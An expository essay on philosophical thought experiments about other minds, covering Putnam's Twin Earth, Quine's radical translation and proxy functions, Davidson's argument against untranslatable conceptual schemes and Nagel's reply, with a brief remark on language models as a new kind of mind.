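# Thought experiments about reasoning and communicating across radically different minds

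## How thought experiments about other minds work

A thought experiment is an imagined case used to test a claim about what is possible, what follows from what, or what a concept covers. Philosophers, AI researchers and novelists have invented many such cases about minds unlike our own, such as those of aliens, talking animals and machines. Most of these cases concern how much two thinkers must have in common before they can understand each other.

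Suppose a radio telescope records a long series of pulses from a distant star. Astronomers would first want to know whether anyone sent it. Regularity alone would be weak evidence of a sender, because some stars naturally pulse regularly. If someone did send it, linguists could try to translate it by pairing stretches of the signal with sentences of a human language. They might succeed with a passage about counting but then reach one that no human sentence fits, because the senders have concepts that humans lack. Even with a complete translation, the two sides might argue for centuries without either changing its mind, because what the senders consider a good reason might not persuade humans.

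Thought experiments about other minds can raise four separate questions: whether a signal comes from a mind, whether we can translate it, whether we share the concepts it expresses, and whether either side could persuade the other. Among humans the answers tend to go together, so people easily treat the questions as one. But an archaeologist can be sure that a tablet carries writing without knowing what it says. Two neighbours can also understand each other perfectly and still disagree about capital punishment all their lives, so a case in which persuasion fails does not show that understanding failed too.

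The second and third questions both concern content, which is what a thought, sentence or internal state represents. The belief that it will rain and the hope that it will rain have the same content. A concept is a component of content that lets a thinker pick out some kind of thing. Someone without the concept of rain could not believe or hope that it will rain.

### A case, a judgment and a claim

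The Roman poet Lucretius argued that space is infinite by imagining someone throwing a spear at the supposed edge of the universe. If the spear flies on, there is no edge there. If it bounces back, something beyond the edge must have stopped it, and that thing takes up space. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) uses this example to illustrate how such reasoning usually works. We picture a situation, let it run, see what happens and draw a conclusion. The example also illustrates how the reasoning can go wrong, because Lucretius overlooked that a space can be finite and still have no edge, as a circle does in one dimension.

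Philosophers often intend an imagined case to be a counterexample to a general claim. *Thought Experiments, Formalization, and Disagreement* (Häggqvist, 2017) gives this argument a simple form, where T is the claim under test, C is the imagined scenario, and P is a prediction about that scenario.

1. C is possible. (◇C)
2. If C were the case, P would be false. (C □→ ¬P)
3. If T is true, then P would be true if C were the case. (T ⊃ (C □→ P))
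4. So T is false. (¬T)

The second premise is the judgment, often called an intuition, that the reader is supposed to supply. A critic can attack any of the three premises, and Häggqvist illustrates the different attacks with the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room. Searle imagines himself in a room, following a rulebook that matches Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. His answers convince the Chinese speakers outside, yet he understands no Chinese, so he argues that running the right program is not enough for understanding. Some critics dispute this judgment because they think the whole system of man, rulebook and room would understand. Others, such as Daniel Dennett, dispute that the scenario is possible, because nobody could follow such a rulebook at the speed the story requires. A critic can also grant both the scenario and the judgment but deny that they are relevant. A case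 that could arise only under other laws of nature is little threat to a theory about how minds work under the actual ones.

The scheme also has a logical gap, which matters more than usual when the imagined minds are very strange. Mulder and Muller (2023), in *Modal-Logical Reconstructions of Thought Experiments*, apply David Lewis's account of "if it were so" sentences, which considers only possible worlds that are similar enough to ours. If C holds only in worlds outside that range, every sentence of the form "if C were the case, then ..." counts as true by default. "P would be false" and "P would be true" then both come out true, so all three premises hold and T is still not refuted. Mulder and Muller repair the argument with an additional premise. In practice, it helps little that an imagined mind is merely possible. It also has to be close enough to what we know for us to have some idea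 of what would be true of it.

### Twin Earth

The most discussed case about content involves two minds that are as alike as possible. Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, used it to try to refute a view he found almost everywhere in traditional philosophy. Häggqvist (2009) points out in *A Model for Thought Experiments* that the view combines two theses: a speaker's psychological state fixes the sense she attaches to a word, and the sense fixes the word's extension, the set of things it is true of. If both theses hold, two people in the same psychological state must be talking about the same things. Here "psychological state" covers only states that do not require anything outside the person to exist, which excludes jealousy of a rival because the rival must exist.

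Putnam supposes that somewhere in the galaxy there is a planet, Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like Earth. Some of its people even speak English. The liquid in its lakes and rain is a compound other than H2O, with a long and complicated formula that he shortens to XYZ. It tastes like water, quenches thirst and is indistinguishable from water at normal temperatures and pressures. When a spaceship arrives from Earth, the crew at first assume that the local word "water" means what it means at home. Once they learn the chemistry, they report that on Twin Earth the word "water" means XYZ.

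Putnam then moves the story back to 1750, when nobody on either planet could have told the liquids apart. Otherwise, a defender of the traditional view could reply that people on the two planets know different chemistry, so their psychological states differ. He takes one typical speaker from each planet, Oscar1 on Earth and Oscar2 on the other, and allows them to be exact duplicates in their feelings, thoughts and inner speech. He says that the word "water" still applied to H2O when Oscar1 used it and to XYZ when Oscar2 did. Their psychological states are the same but the word's extension differs, so psychological state cannot determine extension.

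According to Putnam, the word already had that extension in 1750 because of what people mean when they point at a glass and say "this is water". They mean that water is whatever is the same liquid as this, and as most of what their community calls "water". Scientists have to discover what counts as the same liquid, which may take centuries. So an Englishman in 1750 who called a glass of XYZ "water" would have been wrong, even though nobody around him could have detected the mistake.

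Putnam also uses an everyday example to argue that meanings "just ain't in the head". He could not tell an elm from a beech, and his concept of an elm was exactly the same as his concept of a beech. But when he said "elm" he was talking about elms, because other people in his community could tell the difference.

This is the classic argument for externalism, the view that content depends partly on a thinker's surroundings and history. Putnam's argument was about words, and in 1979 Tyler Burge extended the conclusion to thoughts, so that the two Oscars differ in what they believe as well as in what they say. Miščević (2016) reports in *In Defense of the Twin Earth* that Putnam came to agree. Externalism is now the more popular position, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*, though David Chalmers, Gabriel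 Segal and others defend "narrow content", which depends only on what is inside the thinker, so exact duplicates would share it.

The famous judgment that the liquid on Twin Earth is not water is open to doubt. Miščević points out that Putnam says at the start that the lakes of Twin Earth contain "XYZ and not water", which is what the reader was supposed to decide. When researchers let people decide, the answers are mixed. In *Water is and is not H2O*, Tobia, Newman and Knobe gave 600 people one of several stories about water, gold or tigers and analysed the answers of the 391 who passed a comprehension check. Of those who read about a liquid just like water but with a different chemical make-up, 25% said that it was not water, 21% said that it was, and 54% said that it was water in one sense but not truly water at all in another. When the liquid also looked different and was undrinkable,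 81% said simply that it was not water. In *Reports from Twin Earth*, Haukioja, Nyquist and Jylkkä (2019) likewise found that ordinary speakers give weight to both appearance and underlying nature.

This probably weakens externalism less than it weakens philosophers' confidence. Nearly four in five of those readers accepted at least one sense in which the liquid is not water, and an externalist needs only one such sense to say that the Oscars' words differ in meaning. Whether such surveys can settle anything about meaning is also controversial, as Tobia and colleagues acknowledge.

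The scenario may also be impossible as described. Human bodies are mostly water, so an Oscar who grew up drinking XYZ could hardly be a molecule-for-molecule copy of one who grew up drinking H2O. Putnam says that his stories do not depend on exact copies, and his example of elms and beeches avoids the problem anyway. On a planet with ordinary water where the words "elm" and "beech" are switched, the speakers can be perfect duplicates of speakers on Earth.

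Peter Unger objects that the difference in content explains nothing, a complaint Miščević reports and rejects. Unger imagines the chemist Lavoisier and his double swapping planets just before their discovery. Each still discovers the composition of the liquid now in front of him, unhindered by his earlier thoughts about the other one. Unger seems to be right about predicting what the two chemists will do in the laboratory. But the crew of the spaceship wanted to know what the locals were talking about, and the answer to that depends on the difference in content.

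Twin Earth also separates two of the four questions. Nobody doubts that the Twin Earthlings have minds, and translation is trivially easy. In his *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'* (1982), Putnam says that he would translate the Twin Earth sentence about a glass of water on the table word for word, and that whether he added a footnote about XYZ would depend on why he was translating. A translation that is good enough for everyday conversation may therefore be inadequate for chemistry.

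Externalism has opposing implications for minds very unlike ours. Perfect inner likeness did not guarantee that the two Oscars had the same thing in mind. But if surroundings help to fix content, then two differently built creatures that deal with the same rivers and trees already have something in common. Twin Earth can't show whether that is enough, because its inhabitants are almost identical to us.

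### What imagined minds are for

Twin Earth is meant to show that two people's minds could be the same while their words differ in meaning. The philosopher Roy Sorensen calls such cases necessity refuters because they attack a claim for ruling out too much. His possibility refuters attack a claim for allowing too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an all-powerful God who tries to make a stone too heavy for God to lift. The story makes less sense the more we try to fill it in, which casts doubt on the idea of omnipotence. Philosophers have treated imagined minds in the same way. For instance, they start to describe a being that thinks by an entirely different logic, then argue that no matter how the description is filled in, it doesn't describe a being that thinks.

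Imagined minds can also let us see ourselves from outside. In one of Putnam's examples, a spaceship visits Earth from Twin Earth, where "water" refers to a different liquid. The crew, who call our planet "Twin Earth", report home that the word "water" means H2O here. Nothing in the story favours our use of the word over theirs, so a use that felt like the plain name of a thing turns out to be particular to our planet.

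The standard for judging a thought experiment depends on its purpose. A case meant to show that something is possible fails if it hides a contradiction. A case meant to show that something is impossible aims to produce a contradiction, but its author has to show that no better description of the case would remove it. A story meant to show readers something about themselves can succeed even if its events are impossible, as fables do.

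### The space of possible minds

The minds of human beings, octopuses, Martians and computers can all be pictured as points in a single space that contains every possible mind. The idea goes back to the computer scientist Aaron Sloman's 1984 paper *The structure of the space of possible minds*, which Ball (2022) quotes at length in *The Book of Minds*. Sloman wanted researchers to stop looking for a single boundary between things with minds and things without. He expected "many discontinuities" rather than a smooth scale from the thermostat to the human being, and he proposed describing different sorts of minds by what they can and cannot do. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) includes the minds that evolved on Earth, extraterrestrial minds, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that anyone could build.

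Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, draws the same map with a different purpose. All of humanity fits into a tiny dot on it, and "artificial intelligence" names almost everything outside the dot, so asking what AIs will want is a bit like asking what non-ducks eat. He warns against any sentence that begins "all minds" or "no minds". Among minds whose make-up takes a trillion bits or fewer to specify, he says, such a generalisation has two to the trillionth power chances to be false. (He later used the picture to argue that no argument could move every possible mind.)

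This is a sensible warning against hasty generalisation, but it would be a weak proof, because a large number of candidates does not guarantee an exception. There are infinitely many whole numbers, for example, and none is both even and odd. The size of the map also depends on what its author counts as a mind. In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) equates minds with software and then proves that there are infinitely many of them, but anyone who doubts that every program is a mind can reject his premise. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay asked why he should believe that this space exists at all. For now, it is safest to treat the map as a reminder of how small our sample of minds is.

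Language models have recently added to that sample. A language model is an AI system that learns to predict text and is then trained further to answer and act. People instruct and question these systems every day without being sure that anything inside them resembles human thought. Some old puzzles about aliens have therefore become practical problems in alignment, the effort to get an AI system to act as people intend and by values they accept.

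### When the imagination misleads

Describing a being that thinks but has no beliefs does not make such a being possible. Cooper (2005), in *Thought Experiments*, proposes that a scenario is possible if working it out in full produces a consistent model. But short scenarios leave almost everything out. Kathleen Wilkes made this complaint about philosophers who imagine people splitting in two like amoebas. She argued that they do not say what else would have to be different in such a world, and that without that background we would not know what to say about the people in it.

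The judgments that thought experiments produce are open to suspicion too. Dennett calls many thought experiments "intuition pumps" and thinks they rely on naive everyday concepts. His best evidence is that a retelling can easily reverse the verdict. In Frank Jackson's famous case, a scientist named Mary knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she is shown a red tomato, she seems to learn something new. In Dennett's version, Mary is shown a bright blue banana instead and spots the trick at once, because she already knew how a yellow banana would affect her. In *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026), Erik J. Larson extends the suspicion to popular stories about runaway AI, which he thinks reveal more about our fears than about machines.

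Thought experiments that rely on everyday concepts can still succeed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers Dennett with the example of Galileo, who imagined tossing a ball and watching birds fly inside a smoothly sailing ship, and arrived at a principle of relativity that physicists still use. The physicist Ernst Mach explained such successes by arguing that thought experiments draw on "instinctive knowledge" we have picked up from past experience. If Mach was right, Galileo benefited from a lifetime among moving objects, but we have less reason to trust our intuitions about alien minds, because nearly all the experience behind them comes from dealing with other people. A reader who feels certain that aliens would accept our proofs, or that they could never get our jokes, may only be remembering how humans react to proofs and jokes.

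## Translating a completely unknown language

The American philosopher W. V. Quine asked how much of a foreign language an outsider could learn from behaviour alone. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist among people no outsider has ever met. Their language is unrelated to any she knows, and nobody can interpret for her. Quine called her task radical translation. He admitted that no real linguist faces it in this pure form, because there is usually a chain of neighbouring peoples who each know something of the next language. But the pure case removes hints that ordinary translators rely on, such as similar words in Frisian and English, or the standard equivalents that Hungarian and English speakers have built up through a shared culture.

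Quine's linguist has one advantage, which is that the people she meets are human. They have the same senses as she does and notice a rabbit when she does. If their behaviour still doesn't settle what they mean, a Martian's behaviour probably won't either.

### What the linguist can observe

A rabbit runs past and one of the locals says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "Rabbit", or "Lo, a rabbit", as a first guess. She won't learn much more by waiting for other remarks. Suppose the language has three one-word sentences that mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". Speakers volunteer one remark at a time, so she never hears two of these sentences on the same occasion, and she can't discover that a man who said the one for "Rabbit" would also have agreed to the one for "Animal". She has to ask "Gavagai?" in one situation after another and note whether her informant agrees, disagrees or does neither.

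For this she needs to recognise a yes and a no, and gestures can mislead. Suppose the informant keeps answering her questions with "Evet" or "Yok". She can repeat his own remarks back to him, and the answer she gets is probably "yes", since people usually agree with what they have just said. She can also answer his remarks with each word, and the one that upsets him less is probably "yes". If all her later work runs into trouble, she can reverse the guess.

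Quine then replaced the ordinary notion of meaning with one that such questions can test. The affirmative stimulus meaning of a sentence, for one speaker at one time, is the class of all stimulations that would prompt him to assent to it. A stimulation counts as prompting assent if there is some earlier stimulation after which he would say no to the sentence, then switch to yes after receiving the new one. The negative stimulus meaning is defined the same way with yes and no exchanged, and the stimulus meaning is the pair. For sight, a stimulation is a pattern of light reaching the eyes over a short period, with a blindfold before and after.

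Quine treated patterns of light, rather than rabbits, as what prompts a speaker to say yes to "Gavagai?", because a good fake rabbit would get the same answer. The word "prompt" rules out answers that don't depend on what the speaker is seeing. For example, a man who knew that somebody was away tracking a giraffe would say yes all day if asked about it, whatever was in front of him. With "Gavagai?", seeing the rabbit changes his answer.

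The linguist's translation is now a testable claim that "Gavagai" has roughly the same stimulus meaning for her informant as "Rabbit" has for her. The match can only be rough. The locals may know a kind of fly that hovers near rabbits, and say yes when they glimpse the fly and see the grass move. An informant may also say no when the rabbit's ears are in plain view, because he thinks she is asking whether he has a clear shot. Quine thought that nobody could separate the word's meaning from this background knowledge, because no test distinguishes learning what "gavagai" means from learning about the things themselves.

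Even so, the linguist can use these methods to translate sentences that report what is in plain view, with no more uncertainty than any empirical science has. She can translate words such as "not" and "and" by watching how they change people's verdicts. She can also recognise sentences that everyone accepts no matter what happens, and discover that two sentences always get the same verdict from the same person, even when she can't translate either.

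### Cutting sentences into words

To write a dictionary, the linguist has to translate words as well as whole sentences, and "rabbit" is not the only meaning of "gavagai" that fits the evidence. The word could mean "undetached rabbit part", which applies to an attached ear or foot, or "rabbit stage", which applies to a brief slice of a rabbit's life. Quine also suggested that it could refer to the single scattered object made up of all the rabbits in the world, or to the abstract property of rabbithood. Whenever a rabbit is in view, so is an example of each of the others, so the informant would give the same verdicts on "Gavagai?" whichever meaning was correct.

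Pointing does not help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a rabbit part and a rabbit stage. Counting would help, since one rabbit has many parts, but the linguist could ask for a count only if she already knew the local words for "one", "two" and "same". Suppose she suspects that "tolu" means "is the same as". She touches the rabbit's ear, then its foot, and asks whether this gavagai tolu that gavagai. The informant says yes. If she is right about "tolu", gavagais seem to be whole rabbits, because an ear is not a foot. But the informant's answer also fits other pairs of translations for "gavagai" and "tolu".

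| "gavagai" | "tolu" | What the informant agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| rabbit | is the same as | This rabbit is the same as that rabbit |
| undetached rabbit part | is part of the same animal as | This rabbit part is part of the same animal as that one |
| rabbit stage | is a stage of the same animal as | This rabbit stage is a stage of the same animal as that one |

If a later answer conflicts with one of these pairs, the linguist can adjust her translation of something else, such as the plural ending or the numerals. Quine called such decisions analytical hypotheses. She uses them to divide the sentences she hears into recurring pieces and match those pieces with English words and constructions. She needs them because the speakers can produce infinitely many sentences and she can test only a few. But when she writes "rabbit" in her dictionary, she assumes that these people resemble English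 speakers in having a short word for whole animals and none for their stages.

Quine concluded that two linguists working separately could produce translation manuals that both fit everything any speaker would ever be disposed to say, yet translate countless sentences in incompatible ways. He held that neither linguist would be wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* calls this conclusion sceptical because it implies that no fact settles which translation is correct.

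Quine argued that even someone who grew up speaking both languages could not settle which translation is correct. She has her own way of pairing their sentences, which may well be stored in her nerves, but another bilingual could speak each language exactly as she does and still pair the sentences differently.

Quine made two claims here and supported one better than the other. The first, which anyone can check using the rabbit example, is the inscrutability of reference, meaning that the evidence leaves open what individual words refer to even when it settles what whole sentences report. Quine also believed that two equally good translation manuals could give whole sentences quite different meanings, and sometimes opposite truth values. He offered no example, explaining that somebody would have to translate an entire language twice from scratch to construct one, and the Quine scholar Peter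 Hylton expects none except perhaps highly artificial ones. This second claim therefore rests largely on Quine's sense of how little the evidence could settle.

### Changing what every word refers to

In *Ontological Relativity* (1969) and later books, Quine gave a more general argument that doesn't depend on objects as odd as rabbit stages. It uses a proxy function, a rule that assigns every object another object as its proxy, so that no two objects share a proxy.

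Imagine a tiny language whose speakers talk about only three things: a white rabbit, a red fox and a white stone. The language has three names, "Gav", "Tul" and "Pem", and two predicates, "blit" and "norp". On the ordinary reading, "blit" means "is an animal" and "norp" means "is white". Now suppose each thing has a proxy. The rabbit's proxy is the fox, the fox's is the stone, and the stone's is the rabbit. On the new reading, each name refers to the proxy of what it referred to before, and each predicate is true of the proxies of the things it was true of before.

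| Word | Ordinary reading | New reading |
|---|---|---|
| Gav | the rabbit | the fox |
| Tul | the fox | the stone |
| Pem | the stone | the rabbit |
| blit | true of the rabbit and the fox | true of the fox and the stone |
| norp | true of the rabbit and the stone | true of the fox and the rabbit |

Every word has changed its reference. The language has six simple sentences, and none of them has changed its truth value.

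| Sentence | Ordinary reading | New reading | Truth value on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gav is blit | the rabbit is one of {rabbit, fox} | the fox is one of {fox, stone} | true |
| Tul is blit | the fox is one of {rabbit, fox} | the stone is one of {fox, stone} | true |
| Pem is blit | the stone is one of {rabbit, fox} | the rabbit is one of {fox, stone} | false |
| Gav is norp | the rabbit is one of {rabbit, stone} | the fox is one of {fox, rabbit} | true |
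| Tul is norp | the fox is one of {rabbit, stone} | the stone is one of {fox, rabbit} | false |
| Pem is norp | the stone is one of {rabbit, stone} | the rabbit is one of {fox, rabbit} | true |

The trick works for any number of objects. If *f* is the proxy function, a name that referred to the object *o* now refers to *f*(*o*), and a predicate that was true of the members of the set *E* is now true of the members of *f*(*E*), the set of their proxies. Because no two objects share a proxy, *o* is in *E* exactly when *f*(*o*) is in *f*(*E*), so a sentence that applies the predicate to the name keeps its truth value. Longer sentences do too. For example, "Something is both blit and norp" was true because of the rabbit and is now true because of the fox.

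Painting the rabbit black and asking the speakers whether "Gav is norp" is still true would not show which reading is right. On the ordinary reading, "Gav" names the rabbit and "norp" means "white", so the sentence becomes false. On the new reading, "Gav" names the fox and "norp" means "is the proxy of a white thing". The sentence becomes false here too, because the fox is the proxy of the rabbit, which is no longer white. The two readings agree in every circumstance, so no experiment on the speakers' verdicts could tell them apart. Quine's favourite proxy for a physical object was its "cosmic complement", the whole universe apart from that object. He also applied the argument to English, and even to a person's own words.

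This problem threatens communication less than it seems to. An alien could agree with us about every sentence while, on some interpretation, referring to different things throughout. But by the terms of the argument, the difference would never show up in anything the alien said or did, so it wouldn't lead anyone to misunderstand a warning.

### Replies to Quine

The linguist Noam Chomsky replied in *Quine's Empirical Assumptions* (1968) that Quine had merely described underdetermination, an ordinary feature of science. Every interesting theory goes beyond its evidence, and some rival theory could always fit the same data. Physicists don't infer from this that there is no fact about what electrons are like, so Chomsky saw no reason for linguists to infer that there is no fact about what "gavagai" means. Dolan (1967) had also argued that indeterminacy does not follow from Quine's analysis of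 the translator's job.

Quine argued that translation is worse off than physics, because two conflicting translation manuals could both fit the entire truth about every particle in the universe. He had already written in *Word and Object* that the trouble with a translator's guesses about how to match words across two languages ("analytical hypotheses") was the lack of "an objective matter to be right or wrong about", rather than uncertainty.

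The disagreement is about what counts as a fact about meaning. Chomsky thought that speakers have a mental grammar, and that a linguist's theory is right or wrong about it. Quine kept such things out of the evidence from the start. He said that looking deep into an informant's head would be inappropriate even if we could do it, because he was interested in the public usage that speakers teach one another. This is reasonable for a theory of public usage, but it is a strange basis for concluding that no further facts exist. If the speakers' brains turned out to track whole rabbits and never rabbit stages, most people would take that as evidence about what "gavagai" means.

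Gareth Evans argued in *Identity and Predication* (1975) that the way words combine is evidence against translating "gavagai" as "rabbit part". Suppose the linguist knows the local word for "white" and asks "White gavagai?" in front of a brown rabbit with one white foot. The informant says no. If "gavagai" were true of rabbit parts, he should have said yes, because the foot is a white rabbit part. A defender of the odd translation can reply that the local word for "white" means "part of a white animal". But the speakers also use that word for eggs and clouds, so the defender has to keep revising the translation. For Evans, a theory of meaning has to explain how people understand new combinations from what they know about each word. These speakers' answers depend on how much of the whole rabbit is white, and the straightforward explanation is that "gavagai" is true of whole rabbits.

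Quine could reply that Evans's argument only makes "rabbit" the more convenient translation. He knew that linguists prefer to match short words with conspicuous whole objects, and he accepted this as a rule for writing translation manuals, but not as a law about how people speak. Still, we normally accept the simpler of two explanations as more likely to be true, and it isn't obvious why the study of meaning should be an exception. However, Evans's argument doesn't apply to proxy functions, which reinterpret every name and predicate together so that each combination is true or false as before.

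David Lewis, who also imagined interpreting a man called Karl from the physical facts alone, gives the best answer to this in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) and *Putnam's Paradox* (1984). He held that some ways of grouping things are more natural than others. Animals, for example, resemble one another in ways that a fox and a stone don't. If two interpretations fit a speaker's behaviour equally well, the correct one gives the words more natural referents. In the tiny language, "blit" then means "is an animal" and not "is either the fox or the stone".

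Identifying the right translation takes both naturalness and evidence from the speakers' behaviour. Someone could suggest that "blit" means "is white" and "norp" means "is an animal", with the names "Tul" and "Pem" swapped to match. Both predicates would be perfectly natural, and all six sentences would keep their truth values. But this time painting the rabbit would expose the mistake, because the speakers would stop calling Gav norp even though it is still an animal.

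Hilary Putnam, who had used a similar permutation in his own work, objected that a rule about natural referents is just more theory, because a proxy function can also reinterpret the words "natural" and "refer" in the rule. Lewis replied that he was describing a condition speakers' words have to meet, whether or not anyone states it, and was not asking speakers to accept a sentence about naturalness. That seems right, but it requires believing that some groupings are objectively better than others, independently of any mind's interests, which Quine would have rejected. If Lewis is correct, the condition applies to aliens as much as to humans, so both would tend to have words for the same natural groups.

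### Davidson's case against untranslatable languages

Quine's linguist has too many possible translations, but many writers have been more struck by the possibility that there might be none. They suggest that another culture or species could have a conceptual scheme (a whole system of concepts for dividing up the world) so unlike ours that nothing in its language could be translated into English. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that this idea makes no sense.

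He began by observing that its defenders use their own terms to explain ways of thinking they consider radically different. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf claimed that English and the Hopi language cannot "be calibrated", then used English to explain what sample Hopi sentences mean. Thomas Kuhn wrote that scientists in different traditions "live in different worlds", but he explained older traditions very well in modern terms.

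1. Two creatures have different conceptual schemes only if their languages cannot be translated into each other.
2. So a scheme completely different from ours would belong to a language of which we could translate no significant part.
3. That idea makes sense only if something could qualify as a language without being translatable by us.
4. The only test on offer is that its sentences are largely true.
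5. We do not understand what it is for the sentences of a language to be true independently of translating them.
6. So the idea of a completely different scheme makes no sense.

Davidson's opening premise is that a conceptual scheme is a set of languages that can be translated into one another. He held this because he thought nobody could lose the ability to speak and still be able to think. *Conceptual Schemes and Conceptual Relativism* (2009) argues against identifying schemes with languages made up of sentences. Anyone who believes that animals without speech use concepts of their own to classify things will also doubt this premise.

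Davidson believed that if we can't translate something, it isn't a language. Simply declaring this would be a short cut for the third premise, but he thought it had to be argued for, since stipulating it would convince nobody.

Davidson reached the fourth premise by asking what a conceptual scheme is supposed to do. One answer is that it organises the world, or our experience. But a person can organise a closet only by arranging the separate things in it, so a language that organises things must pick out individual things, such as shoes, mountains or pangs of hunger. Davidson thought such a language would be very like ours. Another answer is that a scheme fits the evidence. He argued that for a theory to fit all possible evidence is just for it to be true, so a scheme different from ours would have to be "largely true but not translatable".

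The fifth premise draws on Convention T, the logician Alfred Tarski's condition for any satisfactory theory of truth for a language. For every sentence of the language, the theory must imply a statement of the circumstances in which that sentence is true, such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". The part after "if and only if" translates the German sentence into English, the language in which we are stating the theory. If we couldn't translate a language, we would have nothing to put there. Davidson took Convention T to capture our best intuition about truth, and concluded that we can't separate truth from translation.

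This is the weakest step. Convention T tests theories of truth stated in a particular language. It shows that we could not state a theory of truth for Martian in English unless we could translate Martian, but a Venusian might state one in Venusian. We also don't need to translate a sentence to think it is true. A student who doesn't understand any of an advanced theorem may have good reason to believe it because competent mathematicians have checked it.

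Georgetown University's teaching notes *Davidson on Truth, Meaning, and Conceptual Schemes* suggest a related criticism, that Davidson confuses whether we have reason to believe that a community is speaking a language with whether it is speaking one. Creatures could be talking even if we had no way to tell. McGinn's *On the Concept of a Conceptual Scheme* agrees with Davidson that we can't form the concept of an alien conceptual scheme, but allows that such schemes might exist.

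### The Saturnian interpreter

Someone who thinks untranslatable languages are possible might look to a go-between for the missing evidence. Suppose Saturnian can be translated into English and Plutonian into Saturnian, but small differences at each step add up, so Plutonian can't be translated into English. The Saturnians could still assure us that the Plutonians are talking.

Davidson asked how we would know that the Saturnian was translating. The Saturnian might tell us so, but we would be relying on our own translation of that remark. If the Saturnian seemed to be reporting conversations that we could not put into English, we would have to wonder whether we had understood Saturnian properly.

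If a Saturnian told us that it could translate Plutonian, a language we could not translate into English, we might fairly wonder whether we had understood the Saturnian, but we might also find that we had. If humans and Saturnians had traded and navigated together for fifty years with few misunderstandings, one surprising report about Pluto would be a poor reason to reject our translations of Saturnian. The example has a different problem. If every Plutonian sentence could be translated perfectly into Saturnian, and every Saturnian sentence perfectly into English, we could translate Plutonian in two steps. For the example to work, something must be lost in each translation, which means that some Saturnian already cannot be fully translated into English. The example therefore depends on the possibility that a language can be only partly translatable.

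### Charity and partial failure

Davidson made a separate argument about partial failure of translation, using the example of a ketch and a yawl, two-masted sailing boats that differ mainly in where the smaller mast stands. A ketch sails by in good light, and a friend with excellent eyesight says, "Look at that handsome yawl". She may have misjudged the mast's position, but more probably she uses "yawl" for what other people call a ketch. Her remark depends on both what she believes and what her words mean, so we can explain it by revising our view of either.

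When we interpret a friend's remark, we can take almost all of the friend's other beliefs and meanings for granted. With a complete stranger we know neither the beliefs nor the meanings, and we seem to need each to work out the other. Davidson thought that the only way to begin was to assume that the stranger is mostly right, which is called the principle of charity. If the stranger accepts a sentence when and only when it is raining, we start by taking the sentence to mean that it is raining. Quine had used the principle too. He advised translators to be more suspicious of a translation manual the odder the beliefs it attributed to people, and gave the example of an entire community that seems to believe that all rabbits are reincarnated men.

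Davidson insisted that charity in this sense, which has nothing to do with kindness, was "not an option" but a requirement for interpreting anyone. Suppose an interpreter decides that "Gavagai" means "There's a fox" and that the speakers mistake every rabbit for a fox. She could just as well have chosen "There's a teapot", because once she stops using what is in front of people to work out what they are talking about, nothing favours one translation over another. Charity still allows for speakers' mistakes if we can explain them, for example by a bad angle or poor light.

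Davidson then applied this to speakers who reject a sentence that we translate as one of our most cherished beliefs. We could say that they have a different concept, or that they have the same concept and a different opinion. As with the yawl, the evidence does not require either description. He concluded that partial failures of translation do not give the idea of different schemes a clear meaning either.

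Aune (1987), in *Conceptual Relativism*, summarises Davidson's view as one on which people's languages are mutually translatable and describe a common world. This view is easy to mistake for the claim that all speakers share one conceptual scheme, which Davidson warned was as wrong as the claim that their schemes differ. If nobody can make sense of schemes being different, he said, nobody can make sense of their being the same.

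### Nagel's nine-year-olds

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel argued that reasoning like Davidson's could be used to rule out truths that we already understand. He imagined people who permanently have the mental age of a nine-year-old. We can translate their language, but they can never learn to understand many truths that other adults understand. He then imagined a world where everyone is like this. One of them wonders whether some truths are beyond anything they could ever conceive, and a philosopher among them answers with Davidson's argument. She says that truth makes no sense apart from translation into a language they know, so talk of truths they could never express is empty.

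We know she would be wrong because we can name some of those truths. Beings as far beyond us as we are beyond the nine-year-olds would know that a human who gave the same argument was wrong, and the point holds whether or not such beings exist. *Nagel* (Sedivy, 2009) quotes Nagel's claim that we can frame the idea of "all the things we can't conceive of" without conceiving of any of them. Nagel pictured a series of conceptions of reality, each containing the last, with ours somewhere in the middle.

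Borgoni and Pedroso's *Is Nagel Davidsonible?* traces the dispute to this kind of picture, in which a single world is accessible from many points of view. Davidson rejected it because he rejected any division between a conceptual scheme and the raw material it works on. But the example of the nine-year-olds relies only on the familiar fact that some people understand things that others can't, so it doesn't need that division.

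Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, defends Davidson in two ways. He objects that Nagel explains why the opposing view is intuitive but never answers the argument from Tarski. He also describes a child watching a chess game in which one player can force checkmate in four moves. The players explain how, using only words the child knows, such as "king" and "move", and demonstrate on the board, but the child still can't follow. So a person's language can express truths that the person can't understand. Davidson could accept that superior beings know things we will never grasp and still maintain that English can express all those things.

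This defence is stronger than it first appears. Mathematicians can define nearly all of their vocabulary from a few simple notions, such as membership in a set, so a nine-year-old's language might need only a few additions to express a hard theorem, though the sentence would be enormously long and no nine-year-old could understand it. The defence is weaker for concepts that can't be defined in the terms available. A person blind from birth may learn a great deal about the word "red", but it is doubtful that any definition in terms of sounds and textures would translate it. The question of alien content is whether another mind could have many such concepts.

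The nine-year-olds also show a gap in the argument about partial failure. Davidson set aside cases where translation works in only one direction, and this is one of them, since we can translate all of their language but they can translate only some of ours. His remaining argument was that we can always redescribe a difference in concepts as a difference in opinion. That is plausible for the yawl, and for people who reject something we believe. But the nine-year-olds have no opinion about general relativity, so we can't redescribe their lack of the concept as a difference in opinion.

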